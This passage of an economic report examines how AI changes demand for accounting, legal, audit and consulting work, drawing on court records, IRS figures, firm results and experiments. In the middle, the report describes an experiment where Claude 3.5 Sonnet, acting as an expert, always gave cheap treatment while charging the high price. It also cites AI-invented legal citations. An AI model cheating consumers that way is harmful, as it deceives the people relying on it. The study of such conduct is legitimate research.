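| Only the chain uses AI | $30,000 | $500 | $200 | 100 | $120,000 | $78,000 |
| The outside firm also cuts its price | $30,000 | $300 | $200 | 300 | $72,000 | $78,000 |

*Invented costs for a chain that files 240 returns a year.*

If AI halves the fixed cost and lowers the inside cost of a return to $200, the threshold falls to 100 returns and the chain should bring the work in-house. If the outside firm responds by cutting its price to $300, the threshold goes back to 300, because the fixed cost and the saving per return are both half what they were at the start. The threshold falls only if AI cuts the fixed cost by a larger percentage than it cuts the gap between the outside price and the inside cost.

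In the last row of the table, the chain has hired nobody and kept its outside firm, but it pays 40% less. Rearranging the formula gives the most a firm can charge before the client would save money by doing the work itself, which is c + F/q. For this chain, that limit falls from $550 to $325 a return. A client with 1,000 returns could refuse to pay more than $230 each. A client with 12 returns would save money by doing them itself only if the firm charged more than $2,700 each, so it can't credibly threaten to leave. AI therefore improves the bargaining position of large clients with repetitive work much more than that of small clients.

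The formula also works for a client with a single job. The furniture retailer needs one company tax return a year, and its accounting firm charges $6,000 for it. Suppose that learning the rules would take $8,000 of the owners' time and preparing the return another $1,000. The threshold is 1.6 returns, so they hire the firm. If a chatbot halves the learning cost, the threshold drops to 0.8, and the owners save $1,000 by doing the return themselves. But if working without an accountant adds a 5% risk of a mistake that costs $40,000 to fix, their expected cost rises by $2,000 and hiring the firm is cheaper again.

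### Going to court without a lawyer

The best evidence that people are doing expert work alone comes from American federal courts, which record whether each party to a civil case has a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues found that, excluding cases brought by prisoners, the share with at least one self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. It rose from 11.6% in the fiscal year to September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, to 16.8% in fiscal 2025.

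To rule out causes that affect a whole court, such as a new filing fee or a backlog, the researchers compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts. Around 90% of prisoners already represented themselves, and prisoners generally have little access to chatbots. The self-represented share of other cases rose by 0.3 percentage points more than the prisoners' share by 2023, 1.5 points more by 2024 and 6.6 points more by 2025. The 2025 figure is larger than the 5.2-point rise in other cases alone because the prisoners' share fell slightly.

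The estimate holds up well under different methods. The prisoners' share had been falling slowly since before 2022, and adjusting for that trend reduces the estimate from 6.6 points to 5.7. Leaving out any single district gives a figure between 6.3 and 6.9. When Zhang and colleagues tested false start dates between 2008 and 2020, the largest increase they found was 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 by the same method for the real period.

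Other results suggest that AI is a cause. Self-representation rose most in cases where a person has to write a long complaint. In civil rights cases, 38% of plaintiffs had no lawyer in 2025, up from an average of 26% between 2010 and 2022. In contract cases, the share rose only from 4% to 7%. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form.

Still, the court records don't show who used AI. The increase follows the growth in ChatGPT's users, but other gradual changes might follow the same pattern. A surge in immigration enforcement also raised the figures by bringing many detention cases to court in 2025. But roughly 3,100 immigration plaintiffs represented themselves that year, too few to explain much of the 19,000 increase in self-represented cases since 2022.

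Lawyers don't seem to have lost much work to self-representation. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, self-represented cases grew 86%, from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases in which every party had a lawyer grew 21%, from 169,308 to 205,232. However, 2022 was a low starting point for represented cases, which were still 3% below their 2019 level in 2025. Households' spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, but it was already well above that trend in 2021.

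Both kinds of case can grow together because some people who now represent themselves would otherwise have dropped their claims. Suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 60% of the time, while people without one win 30% of the time and put in effort worth $2,400. Anyone with a claim worth less than $8,000 does best to drop it, and anyone with a claim above $12,000 does best to hire the lawyer. Those in between represent themselves. If AI halves the effort, that range widens to claims between $4,000 and $16,000. The claims from $4,000 to $8,000 are new to the courts and take no work from lawyers, who lose only the claims from $12,000 to $16,000.

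The example assumes that AI doesn't change the odds of winning. Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often, so some of these new litigants may be worse off than they expected.

Small businesses that go without bookkeeping help or financial advice are like the people who used to drop their claims. If AI lets them do a rough version of the work themselves, accountants lose no business. But taxpayers have to file a return anyway, so a paid preparer loses a client whenever one starts preparing the return alone.

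### In-house lawyers and cheaper law firms

Companies have not visibly shifted legal work to their own staff since generative AI arrived. In 2010, 22.8% of lawyers on private-sector payrolls worked outside the legal industry, chiefly in companies' legal departments. That share had already reached 28.7% in 2019, before generative AI, and was 29.0% in 2024. Zhang and colleagues also found that industries where more businesses use AI did not add in-house lawyers faster than others.

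The figures end in 2024, when the tools were much weaker, and they count employees rather than work. A legal department of ten that uses AI to handle 10% more contracts has brought work in-house without hiring anyone. An outside firm may also have kept the contracts by cutting its price, as in the shop chain's case.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI isn't yet reliable enough to replace outside lawyers. On a test from the legal software company Harvey, the best model fully completed about a quarter of the tasks in October 2026, up from 7% in May. All three researchers work for micro1, and one of the researchers led the work on three other legal AI tests that micro1 publishes and the paper cites. Their employer's interest matters mainly for this explanation, because their court and employment figures come from public records.

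In law, the clearest shift is towards cheaper firms. In 2025, billable hours rose only 0.1% at 50 of the 100 largest American law firms, while midsize firms reported growth of about 5% in the second half of the year. A standard hour costs more than $1,000 at the top firms and about $600 elsewhere, so a client who moves 100 hours of routine work from a top firm to a cheaper one saves around $40,000. The top firms still raised their rates.

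Cheaper firms may also be adopting AI faster. Among 41 large firms, those whose junior lawyers reported the most use of AI tended to earn less per lawyer. But companies were moving work to cheaper firms long before 2022. For example, hours in the tax practices of large law firms had already fallen 5% from their 2019 level by 2022, and were 7% below it in 2025.

Most accountants, by contrast, work outside accounting firms, so most companies large enough to keep their own accountants busy already do their routine accounting in-house. If AI moves more work in-house, it will probably be specialised work that comes up too rarely to justify a full-time expert, such as valuing a business or researching an unusual tax question. A finance department could use AI to do this work without hiring.

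### Who prepares tax returns?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, counts the electronic returns that taxpayers prepare themselves and those that professionals prepare. Its *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026) compare two filing seasons at the same point, about ten days after the deadline.

| Individual returns received | 25 April 2025 | 24 April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
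| Electronic, from professionals | 73.5 million | 73.9 million | +0.6% |
| Electronic, self-prepared | 64.1 million | 65.3 million | +1.9% |
| All others, chiefly on paper | 5.0 million | 3.0 million | −40% |
| Total | 142.6 million | 142.2 million | −0.2% |

Self-prepared returns grew faster than professionally prepared ones, but both increased, and the self-prepared share of electronic returns rose only from 46.6% to 46.9%. Even this small shift may have little to do with AI. The IRS recorded two million fewer paper returns, and if about 60% of those taxpayers switched to filing their own returns electronically, they would account for the whole increase in self-prepared ones. *Less people and better results* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS had lost 27% of its staff, so it may also have been slower to record paper returns.

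The date of the count also matters, because early figures can make it look as if clients are leaving their accountants. On 6 March 2026, professionals' returns were 2.0% behind the previous year and self-prepared ones were 1.8% ahead, according to the IRS. By late April, professionals had more than caught up. The agency expected 164 million returns in all (IRS (2026), in its announcement of the filing season), so about 20 million were still to come. Professionals probably prepare a large share of the late returns, because accountants often request extensions for their clients.

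Changes in tax law and at the IRS also make the two years hard to compare. The IRS had closed Direct File, its free online filing service, and taxpayers faced significant new rules from the One Big Beautiful Bill, a 2025 tax law, according to Going Concern's *The IRS Delivered a Smooth Filing Season Again This Year, Says IRS* (2026). Some former Direct File users will have bought tax software, and others hired someone. The new rules could also send confused taxpayers to a professional, which would hide any loss of clients to AI.

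Taxpayers have changed their behaviour less than litigants, probably because they already had consumer tax software, and nearly half of electronic filers were preparing their own returns. People writing a federal complaint had no such help until chatbots arrived. A tax return is also mostly a set of forms, like a claim in a small claims court, so AI can save little writing. People who still pay a preparer have already turned down the software, so AI will have to offer them something the software lacked, perhaps answers to questions about an unusual situation, such as a rented-out room or shares from an employer.

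These figures cover individual returns, including those of business owners whose profits go on their personal returns. They don't cover companies' own returns, bookkeeping or advice. They also leave out clients who still use an accountant but ask a chatbot the questions they used to pay $400 an hour to ask, a smaller change that could matter to firms.

### Consulting clients

Consulting clients say openly that they are using AI to spend less on outside firms. The Financial Times interviewed companies around the world about this in the summer of 2026, focusing mostly on large IT projects. The Irish Times carries the article as *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026).

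Some of the companies have brought work in-house. Commerzbank, a large German bank, used to pay outside firms to work out how its old computer systems depended on each other, which sometimes took months. Its head of AI says he can now have AI prepare the analysis within days. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, analysed its sales promotions in eight weeks with software from Palantir, and its chief executive says the company is spending less on consultants. SharkNinja still paid an outside supplier, but a technology company rather than a consulting firm.

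Other clients want the same firms to do the work with fewer people or for less money. The German drugmaker Bayer uses 30 AI agents for coding and testing in a six-year overhaul of its business software, and wants significantly fewer consultants on each stage. The American drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb has pressed its advisers to lower their costs or to stop billing by the hour. Its technology chief, Greg Meyers, doesn't mind if they earn higher margins as long as his company shares in the savings. If it isn't satisfied, he says, "it has never been easier to take that work in-house." As with the shop chain with 240 returns, this threat can lower the fee even if the company never carries it out.

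Interviews like these are weak evidence of how much work clients have moved in-house. Executives who are negotiating with consultants have a reason to exaggerate how easily they could do without them, and reporters look for companies with something to say. Spending figures are more reliable. UniCredit, an Italian bank, spent 24% less on outside consultants in the first half of 2026, and the French bank Société Générale spent 9% less. But banks cut consulting budgets for many reasons, so these figures don't show how much of the work AI replaced.

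The market as a whole is still growing. Source Global, a research company, expected clients to spend $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026, 8% more than in 2025. Of that, $236 billion was for putting systems in place, the work that AI most threatens, and $140 billion was for advice on new technology, including AI itself. Some companies are also moving work to outside firms. British American Tobacco is outsourcing 3,500 roles to Accenture and other companies as part of an AI-focused savings programme.

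In Source Global's survey of technology consulting clients, 55% expected to use the Big Four more over the next 12 months, down from 80% a year earlier. The drop may have causes other than AI, since only one in three clients said an IT project run by outside advisers had fully succeeded.

### Accenture's 2026 results

Accenture, a consulting and outsourcing company, is a useful test because it does the kind of work these clients want to cut and, unlike the Big Four, publishes quarterly results. Its consulting business sells projects, while its managed services business runs clients' systems and office functions under long contracts. Changes in demand appear in bookings, the value of contracts signed in a period, before they appear in revenue.

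Accenture's bookings fell 1.9% to $19.3 billion in the quarter to May 2026 (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026, *Accenture postQ*). Consulting bookings rose 13%, but managed services bookings fell 15%. Companies taking work in-house would cause a fall like this, and Meyers had said that the cost of such services was "collapsing". Accenture's managers blamed the postponement of several large contracts.

The next quarter's results supported the managers' account. Bookings rose 4% to $22.2 billion, and revenue for the year to August rose $4.5 billion to $74.2 billion (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*). But bookings for the two quarters combined were only about 1% higher than a year earlier. A weaker dollar probably accounts for that increase, since third-quarter revenue grew 6% in dollars but 3% in local currencies (Accenture, 2026). So demand was roughly flat over the half-year.

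Jain and Khandelwal's figures also give a rough split between AI work and everything else. AI-related bookings rose 53% in the third quarter to $2.3 billion, which implies about $1.5 billion a year earlier. All other bookings therefore fell from about $18.2 billion to $17.0 billion, or nearly 7%. Some of this fall may be relabeling, because Accenture can now count a project it once sold as a software upgrade as an AI project. The late contracts also account for part of it. Even so, AI bookings grew by less than other bookings fell that quarter.

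Accenture's troubles have causes besides AI. Jain and Khandelwal report that weak demand from the US federal government and an uncertain spending environment led the company to narrow its revenue growth forecast for the year to between 3% and 4%. Disruption in the Middle East also made clients more cautious about optional consulting projects. The company expected federal work to recover the following year, which would raise its revenue even if AI kept reducing the work companies buy.

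Accenture forecasts growth of 3% to 6% in local currencies for the year to August 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Accenture Q4 FY2026* (2026). Jain and Khandelwal estimate that recent acquisitions contribute roughly two percentage points. If the forecast includes that contribution, the existing business would grow by about 1% to 4%. For comparison, Source Global expected the technology consulting market to grow by 8% in 2026, although that figure may be in dollars and include price rises.

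Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, told investors in October that AI could affect the company's business "more than ever before", but that it would create far more demand than it replaced. She aims for mid-single-digit annual growth for two years, then up to high single digits from the year beginning September 2028, according to Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026). The faster growth that would support her prediction is therefore not expected for another two years.

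## Why do clients still pay for a human expert?

Clients who hire an accountant often need more than a finished tax return or set of accounts. The law may require an expert's signature, a bank may want an outsider's opinion, and the client may want someone to pay if the work is wrong. A better AI model alone doesn't remove these needs, but a change in the law or a cheap insurance policy might.

### Legal requirements

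The law does more than price to set the number of audits, and governments can change that number quickly.

Britain raised the size limits for small companies that can go without an audit, for financial years starting on or after 6 April 2025 (THP, *Audit exemption thresholds change*). The turnover limit rose from £10.2 million to the current £15 million and the asset limit from £5.1 million to £7.5 million, according to *Changes to company size thresholds* by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales.

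The Department for Business and Trade's impact assessment, *The Companies (Non-financial Reporting) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), estimated that 14,000 medium-sized companies would be reclassified as small. Their median audit fee was about £13,000, so they could save up to £179 million a year by no longer buying audits. They made up roughly 9% of the 151,000 or so companies that had been too large for the small-company rules or barred from them. If all audits were the same size, AI would have to cut the hours on 47,000 audits by 30% to remove as much work.

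The £179 million is an upper limit because it assumes that every eligible company drops its audit. The department expected some to keep theirs so they could borrow more easily.

*Modernising corporate reporting*, a UK government consultation that ran from 7 September to 30 November 2026, proposed a much larger change that may follow, extending the audit exemption to medium-sized companies. These are companies within at least two of three limits (£54 million of turnover, £27 million of assets and 250 employees). The department's earlier figures imply that about 41,000 companies are in this group. If each paid £14,500, the median fee before the department adjusted it for inflation, they would spend about £590 million a year on audits. This figure is rough because larger companies in the group pay more, while some companies are subsidiaries that already go without an audit and others would choose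 to keep one.

Ministers justified both changes as a way to adjust for inflation and cut the cost of regulation, not as a response to AI. They also withdrew a planned law to reform auditing because of the cost of regulation, according to ICAEW's *Introducing the Modernisation of Corporate Reporting*. Governments can also create more work for auditors, as the United States did with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

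When an audit is optional, a company's decision to buy one depends partly on the fee. Suppose a newly exempt company has a £2 million loan, and its bank charges half a percentage point less if the accounts are audited. The audit then saves the company £10,000 a year in interest, so it would drop the audit at a fee of £14,500 but keep it at £9,000. AI that reduces the cost of performing audits could therefore preserve some of the demand that deregulation puts at risk, provided auditors cut their fees.

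Governments can also keep a check but drop the rule about who may carry it out. Some British charities need an independent examination of their accounts, which is lighter than an audit. The government is raising the income level above which the examiner must hold a professional qualification from £250,000 to £500,000. About 9,000 charities will no longer have to hire a qualified examiner, saving £23 million a year, according to ICAEW's *New charity financial thresholds*, or about £2,600 each. ICAEW opposed the change because it worried about quality. AI tools make such reforms more important, because an unqualified examiner with a good tool can compete for work previously reserved for qualified examiners.

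### What audit regulators say about AI

When a rule requires an auditor to sign the opinion, the number of people who work on the audit still depends on what regulators expect the signer to have done.

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and AI agents in audits. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes this as the first such guidance from any audit regulator and says the tools can improve quality and efficiency. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* says the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, keep full responsibility for its quality. In PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI*, the FRC adds that "it is people – the firms and Responsible Individuals – who are accountable". Responsible Individuals are the people a British firm authorises to sign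 audit opinions.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds. The tool's output may be deficient, for example if it misses a bill because nobody gave it the right file. The output may be sound but misused, as when a junior treats a summary of a contract as proof of its terms. Or the firm's methodology may allow a use of the tool that breaks auditing standards, even if everyone follows the instructions. In all three cases the firm or its staff are at fault, and an auditor can't answer a regulator by blaming the software.

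According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the safeguards the FRC describes include testing, certification, staff training and review. All of these take human time, though a firm can spread the cost of testing a tool over thousands of audits.

American regulators have published less on AI. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, clarified the engagement partner's duty of due professional care in a new general standard (Federal Register, 2024). Its rule changes on technology cover data analysis in general but not AI, according to *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* from CalCPA, California's society of CPAs. They contain no safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect a firm if something went wrong. Firms assume that the older standards let them use AI if they validate it properly. So far they have mostly used generative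 AI for administration and research, such as drafting memos.

Christina Ho, then a PCAOB member, said in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind and that firms needed guidance on validating models, documentation and quality control (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025)). The board's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job and will make accounting stronger (Hood (2026), *PCAOB's Logothetis*). In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the profession's national body, issued advice on the use of AI by auditors and their clients, warning that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism (Bacudo (2026), *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

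Regulators in both countries therefore still hold people responsible for the audit opinion. This protects the jobs of those who sign the opinion more than the jobs of those who gather the evidence. If a regulator accepted that a validated tool could match all of a client's invoices with its delivery records, the partner would still sign, but the juniors who used to do the matching would have less work.

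### Someone to hold liable

A client who gets bad tax advice from a firm can complain, demand a refund or sue, while the terms of a general chatbot usually give its user little chance of compensation. Liability also gives the firm a reason to check its work. For example, if an unnoticed error would cost a firm $500,000 in claims and fines, an extra hour of a manager's review, at $70 in pay, is worthwhile when it prevents more than one such error in about 7,000 jobs. As tools make fewer errors, each hour of checking prevents fewer of them, and the firm has less reason to pay for it.

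Clients can hold a firm liable for its work, but the work may still contain errors, as Deloitte's report for the Australian government did. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in mid-2025, Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

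In October 2025, the department published a corrected version disclosing that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Accountability worked to some extent. The department knew whom to hold responsible, got a corrected report and recovered part of its money. But it had paid for expert review and still received invented references. It took an outsider who knew the legal literature well to notice that the works didn't exist, and most clients hire an expert because they don't know the subject that well.

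The department in this case needed a firm that could correct the report and return money, regardless of how many people had written it. A firm is just as liable for a report produced by two people using AI as for one produced by ten people. Liability can therefore protect firms' sales while their staff numbers fall.

### Trust when quality is hard to judge

A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer can't judge well even after receiving it. For example, the furniture retailer's owners can't tell whether their tax return claimed every deduction or whether the accountant checked the stock figures.

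Sellers of credence goods can cheat in three ways. Overtreatment is selling more than the client needs, such as a full audit when the bank would accept a review. Undertreatment is doing too little, such as signing off accounts without opening the files. Overcharging is billing for work that the seller didn't do, such as charging three hours for research that AI did in two minutes. Licences, liability, professional ethics and many experts' wish to treat clients fairly all discourage cheating.

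*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested what happens to such a market when AI replaces the expert. In each round, four experts competed for four consumers. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and didn't know which. Solving it was worth 10 points. A major treatment solved either problem and cost the expert 6 points, while a minor one solved only the small problem and cost 2. The experts posted a price for each treatment. A consumer could choose an expert or stay out of the market and keep 1.6 points. The expert knew the consumer's problem, chose the treatment and decided which of the two prices to charge.

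Erlei compared three sets of rules:

- With no rules, an expert could give the minor treatment and charge for the major one.
- With verifiability, consumers could see which treatment they got, so the expert had to charge the price for that treatment. The expert could still choose the wrong treatment.
- With liability, the expert had to solve the problem but could still overcharge.

Under the first set of rules, a selfish expert always gives the minor treatment and charges for the major one. If the major treatment's price is 5, a consumer gets 10 points half the time and expects 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0, which is worse than staying out. A market of purely selfish experts therefore attracts consumers only if competition pushes the price down to about 3, and even then consumers with big problems don't get the treatment they need.

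People did better than that prediction. With no rules, about two-thirds of consumers went to a human expert, and most experts treated them honestly, though about 30% of experts planned to cheat at least one of their four possible clients. Erlei then replaced the human experts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and instructed it to earn as much as possible for a human who would keep the money. The consumers were still people and knew they were dealing with AI.

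| Market rules | Efficiency, human experts | Efficiency, AI experts | Experts' share of earnings, human | Experts' share of earnings, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 61% | 37% | 30% | 59% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | 27% | 44% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% | 34% | 62% |

*Results of Erlei's experiments, for the AI without extra training data. Efficiency is what everyone earned as a share of the most they could have earned.*

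Without liability, markets with human experts were more efficient than markets with AI experts for two reasons. More consumers took part, with 66% going to a human expert and 44% to an AI expert when there were no rules. Consumers also got the right treatment more often from human experts, because the AI always chose the minor treatment. The AI's human owner still earned more than a human expert, because consumers paid the high price for that minor treatment. An expert who cares only about income would therefore prefer to use the AI, even though it makes the market as a whole less efficient.

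Liability removed the difference in participation, and 78% of consumers used the expert whether it was human or AI. When a seller has to solve the problem, people seem to care much less whether the seller is human. Under liability, one version of the model, which had seen records of earlier markets between AIs, charged a top price of 6 instead of 8, and consumers earned more with it than with human experts.

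In a further experiment, human experts could let the AI set their prices and choose treatments, and most did. Some could also choose whether to tell the AI to maximise their own income, maximise the total income of expert and consumer, or be fair to both, or to give it no stated goal. A small majority of those who used the AI chose one of the two goals that took the consumer's income into account.

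With no rules and these instructions hidden from consumers, efficiency was 52%, below the 61% for human experts alone. When Erlei disclosed the instructions, efficiency rose to 74%. The share of consumers choosing an AI set to maximise its owner's income fell from 53% to 11%, and the share choosing one set to maximise total income rose from 20% to 58%. Human experts who didn't use AI also lost clients, because consumers couldn't see their intentions.

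In this experiment, many people were also willing to pay more for a human when they knew that the AI was working against them, but otherwise consumers tended to choose the lower price. When every AI expert had to maximise its owner's income and the market had no rules, the AI charged less than most human experts. Only 20% of consumers chose a human when they couldn't see the AI's instructions, compared with 53% when they could.

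Real tax advice differs from this game in ways that could matter. Participants met only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect, and every expert made a perfect diagnosis. The disclosed instructions were true because Erlei controlled them. An accounting firm could announce that its AI puts clients first while telling it to sell as many services as possible, and Erlei expects clients to dismiss such promises unless a regulator enforces them. The premium for human tax advice in a real market would also depend on the client and the problem. A trial that offered the same advice from a human, from AI and from both at different prices would measure it more directly.

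Trust in AI may grow as people use it, but buyers learn little about the quality of a credence good by using it. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in one tax return in five, and the tax authority examines one return in 200. A client's chance of learning about a mistake in any year is one in 1,000, so after ten years 99% of clients would have had no trouble. They might reasonably recommend the tool, although it had made an average of about two serious mistakes in each one's returns. Firms could therefore lose clients well before AI is as accurate as an accountant. A few widely reported mistakes could quickly reverse the trend.

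### Knowledge of the client's affairs

An accountant who has worked for the retailer for six years knows that one owner plans to retire, that the bank dislikes surprises, and that a large payment every March is a family loan. Much of this isn't in the accounts. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) draws on the sociologist Andrew Abbott's description of professional work as diagnosis, inference and treatment. Knowledge of the client matters most for diagnosis, because the owners may not know which facts to mention. An AI tool can answer the owners' question, but a good accountant may realise that they should have asked a different one.

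This knowledge also makes it costly to change accountants. Suppose a new firm would need 15 hours, at $200 an hour, to understand the retailer's business. If the owners expect to stay for three years, a rival would have to charge $1,000 a year less to offset that $3,000. An AI system that reads six years of tax returns, emails and contracts might cut the learning time to three hours and the discount needed to $200 a year. The retailer would still want an accountant who knows the business, but it could change accountants more easily.

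The owners could also give the information to their own AI tool. As more of a company's business runs through connected email, banking and accounting software, less of it is known only to the accountant. The accountant's most durable advantage is what they learn in conversation, such as a disagreement between the two owners that neither would put in writing. That helps a partner or manager who talks to the owners, but does little for a junior who only sees their files.

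### Banks, investors and tax authorities

Sometimes the client would be happy with AI's work, but someone else has to accept it. Armstrong Watson's *FRS 102 changes, audit thresholds and what they mean* (2026) warns British companies that lenders may still require audited accounts after the law stops requiring them. A bank that has never met the borrower can't easily check its figures, and the borrower has a reason to make them look better than they are. An independent accountant's opinion is useful because the accountant risks their reputation and licence by giving it.

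The UK government points out that a company may discover that it needs three years of audited accounts only when it applies for a loan. By then it is too late to get them cheaply or quickly. A cautious owner might therefore pay for an audit now in case the company needs to borrow later.

Lenders and investors can also use evidence other than an audit. The consultation asks whether a new voluntary check, lighter than an audit, could satisfy lenders at a lower cost. It notes that investors already ask their own questions, consult outside data and carry out inspections before they invest. A bank could also have its own AI read a borrower's bank transactions every day, which might show more about the borrower's ability to repay than an audit opinion several months old. If banks preferred that, borrowers would lose one reason to buy an audit. The banks would need some staff to run the system,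 but probably fewer than the auditors it replaced.

Tax authorities are different because taxpayers can't choose another one. In the United States, lawyers, CPAs and enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS) can represent any taxpayer before the IRS, but a chatbot can't. Representation is most valuable in a dispute, and findings by Dubin and his colleagues suggest that the threat of a dispute makes people more likely to pay for ordinary tax preparation.

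A British case shows the risk of going without expert help. In 2023, Felicity Harber appealed against a tax penalty and supported her case with nine earlier decisions that did not exist. The tribunal accepted that AI had probably invented them and that she hadn't known, but she lost her appeal. Newer tools that search real legal databases make this mistake less likely, and most letters from a tax authority are simpler than an appeal. A taxpayer who receives a letter about a missing form may need only a clear explanation and a draft reply, which AI can already provide.

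### Could a guarantee replace a human signature?

If clients pay accountants partly to protect themselves against mistakes, an insurer or software company could sell that protection separately. Makers of consumer tax software already promise to pay penalties and interest caused by their programs' calculation errors. These promises generally don't cover users' own mistakes, such as entering the wrong figures or misunderstanding a rule, which an accountant is more likely to prevent.

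Insurance could change the retailer's choice about its tax return. Preparing it with a chatbot would take $5,000 worth of the owners' time. That is less than the firm's fee, but the 5% risk of a $40,000 mistake makes the chatbot the more expensive option. An insurer that adds 30% for its expenses and profit would charge $2,600 to cover that risk, bringing the total to $7,600, so the owners would still do better to hire the firm. If a better tool cuts the risk to 1%, the premium falls to $520 and the total to $5,520. The owners would then prepare the return themselves, even though they still don't trust the tool completely.

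An insurer would first need to know how often the tool makes mistakes in real clients' returns, which tests with prepared files don't measure. It would also need to account for the risk of one mistake affecting many clients. If 10,000 insured clients each have an independent 1% risk of a claim in a year, about 100 will claim, costing $4 million at $40,000 a claim. But if an update makes the tool misread a rule that affects 2,000 of them, the claims could reach $80 million. Human accountants make mistakes too, but thousands of them are less likely to start making the same one at the same time.

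British law lets a subsidiary, a company that another company controls, skip its own audit if its parent guarantees its debts and it meets certain other conditions. The subsidiary's suppliers then rely on the parent's guarantee instead of an auditor's opinion, which works because they mainly want to be paid. A guarantee would be harder to use for a listed company, because its shareholders need to know what the business is worth and are not owed a fixed sum that anyone could guarantee. The exempt subsidiary is also still included in the parent's group accounts, which must be audited.

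## Do fees fall when the hours fall?

Clients who keep their accountants can still ask for a share of what AI saves, as KPMG did in 2025. Grant Thornton UK audits KPMG International, the British organisation that coordinates KPMG's national partnerships. KPMG argued that AI should make the audit cheaper and threatened to find another auditor unless Grant Thornton cut its fee significantly, according to people familiar with the talks (The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*). KPMG also said that its books were not especially complicated, and that Grant Thornton had known them for years and could work faster.

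The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025. KPMG would have paid in pounds, so the cut may have been slightly different in that currency. Grant Thornton wouldn't discuss the talks but said its fees cover the cost of its people and technology. KPMG International, which had stressed the savings when it was the client, told reporters that AI systems can add costs and that AI's most likely effect on audits is to improve their quality.

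Neither side has published the hours. If AI cut them by 14%, Grant Thornton passed on the whole saving. If AI cut them by 30%, pass-through was only about 0.43. If the hours didn't change, KPMG simply bargained well, which is quite possible. One company in a recent survey of finance leaders invited competing bids, stayed with its auditor and still got a reduction of 25% to 30%, according to FERF's *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*. (FERF is the research arm of Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers.)

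KPMG is also an unusual client because it knows from its own work what an audit costs and what the tools can do. Its audit is small, too, since the median company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies paid its auditor $7.96 million for fiscal 2024, 22 times what KPMG paid.

### Audit fees across the market

American companies' audit fees have kept rising. Companies that report to the SEC paid a record $18.7 billion for audits in fiscal 2025, even though the number reporting fees fell to 6,674, the lowest in 20 years, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026). Average total fees per company rose 7%, from $3.14 million to $3.36 million.

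Both figures in that comparison come from the same edition. The previous edition, Ideagen's *Audit Fee Trends*, reported total fees of $21.7 billion from 6,656 companies for fiscal 2024. Comparing the two editions would misleadingly suggest that fees had fallen 14% while the number of companies had grown slightly.

The totals in the two editions seem to cover different services. Dividing the older total by the number of companies gives $3.26 million, exactly the average in that edition. Dividing the newer total of $18.7 billion the same way gives $2.8 million, well below that edition's average of $3.36 million. The newer total therefore probably covers audits alone, while the average includes other services that companies buy from their auditors. If so, the 7% rise is in everything companies pay their auditors, not just audit fees.

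Part of the rise is inflation: with consumer prices up about 3%, a 7% increase in fees is roughly 4% in real terms. Clients' growth matters too. In fiscal 2022 the average audit fee rose 11%, but fees per million dollars of client revenue fell 6%, according to Brasseur (2023) in *AA report*. Prices rose about 8% that year, so the average fee rose about 3% after inflation.

Dividing fees by revenue overcorrects for client growth, however, because audit fees normally grow more slowly than revenue. FERF found that companies with revenue of $1 billion to $5 billion paid 0.116% of revenue in audit fees, while larger companies paid 0.057%. At those rates, a company with $4 billion in revenue and one with $8 billion would both pay about $4.6 million. A growing client's fee can therefore fall as a share of revenue even if its auditor has saved no time.

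British audit fees have also risen, but more slowly than before. The FRC reports that the average audit fee from public interest entities grew 7% in 2024, compared with 27% a year earlier. Total fees from these audits grew 4%, which implies that auditors did about 3% fewer of them.

Audit fees from the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, rose 1% in 2024, less than inflation, while fees from the next 250 companies rose 11%. The smaller rise may reflect the largest companies' bargaining power, or a pause after their 17% increase in 2023. Ten audits make up 31% of the fees of all 350 companies, so a few negotiations can move the total. The FRC, the UK audit regulator, also lists wages, risky clients, audit firms' technology spending and changes in which companies are in the index as reasons why fees move.

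Twenty-nine of the 350 companies changed auditor in 2024, up from 12 the year before, and all 29 moved from one Big Four firm to another. More clients were therefore changing auditor, as KPMG threatened to do.

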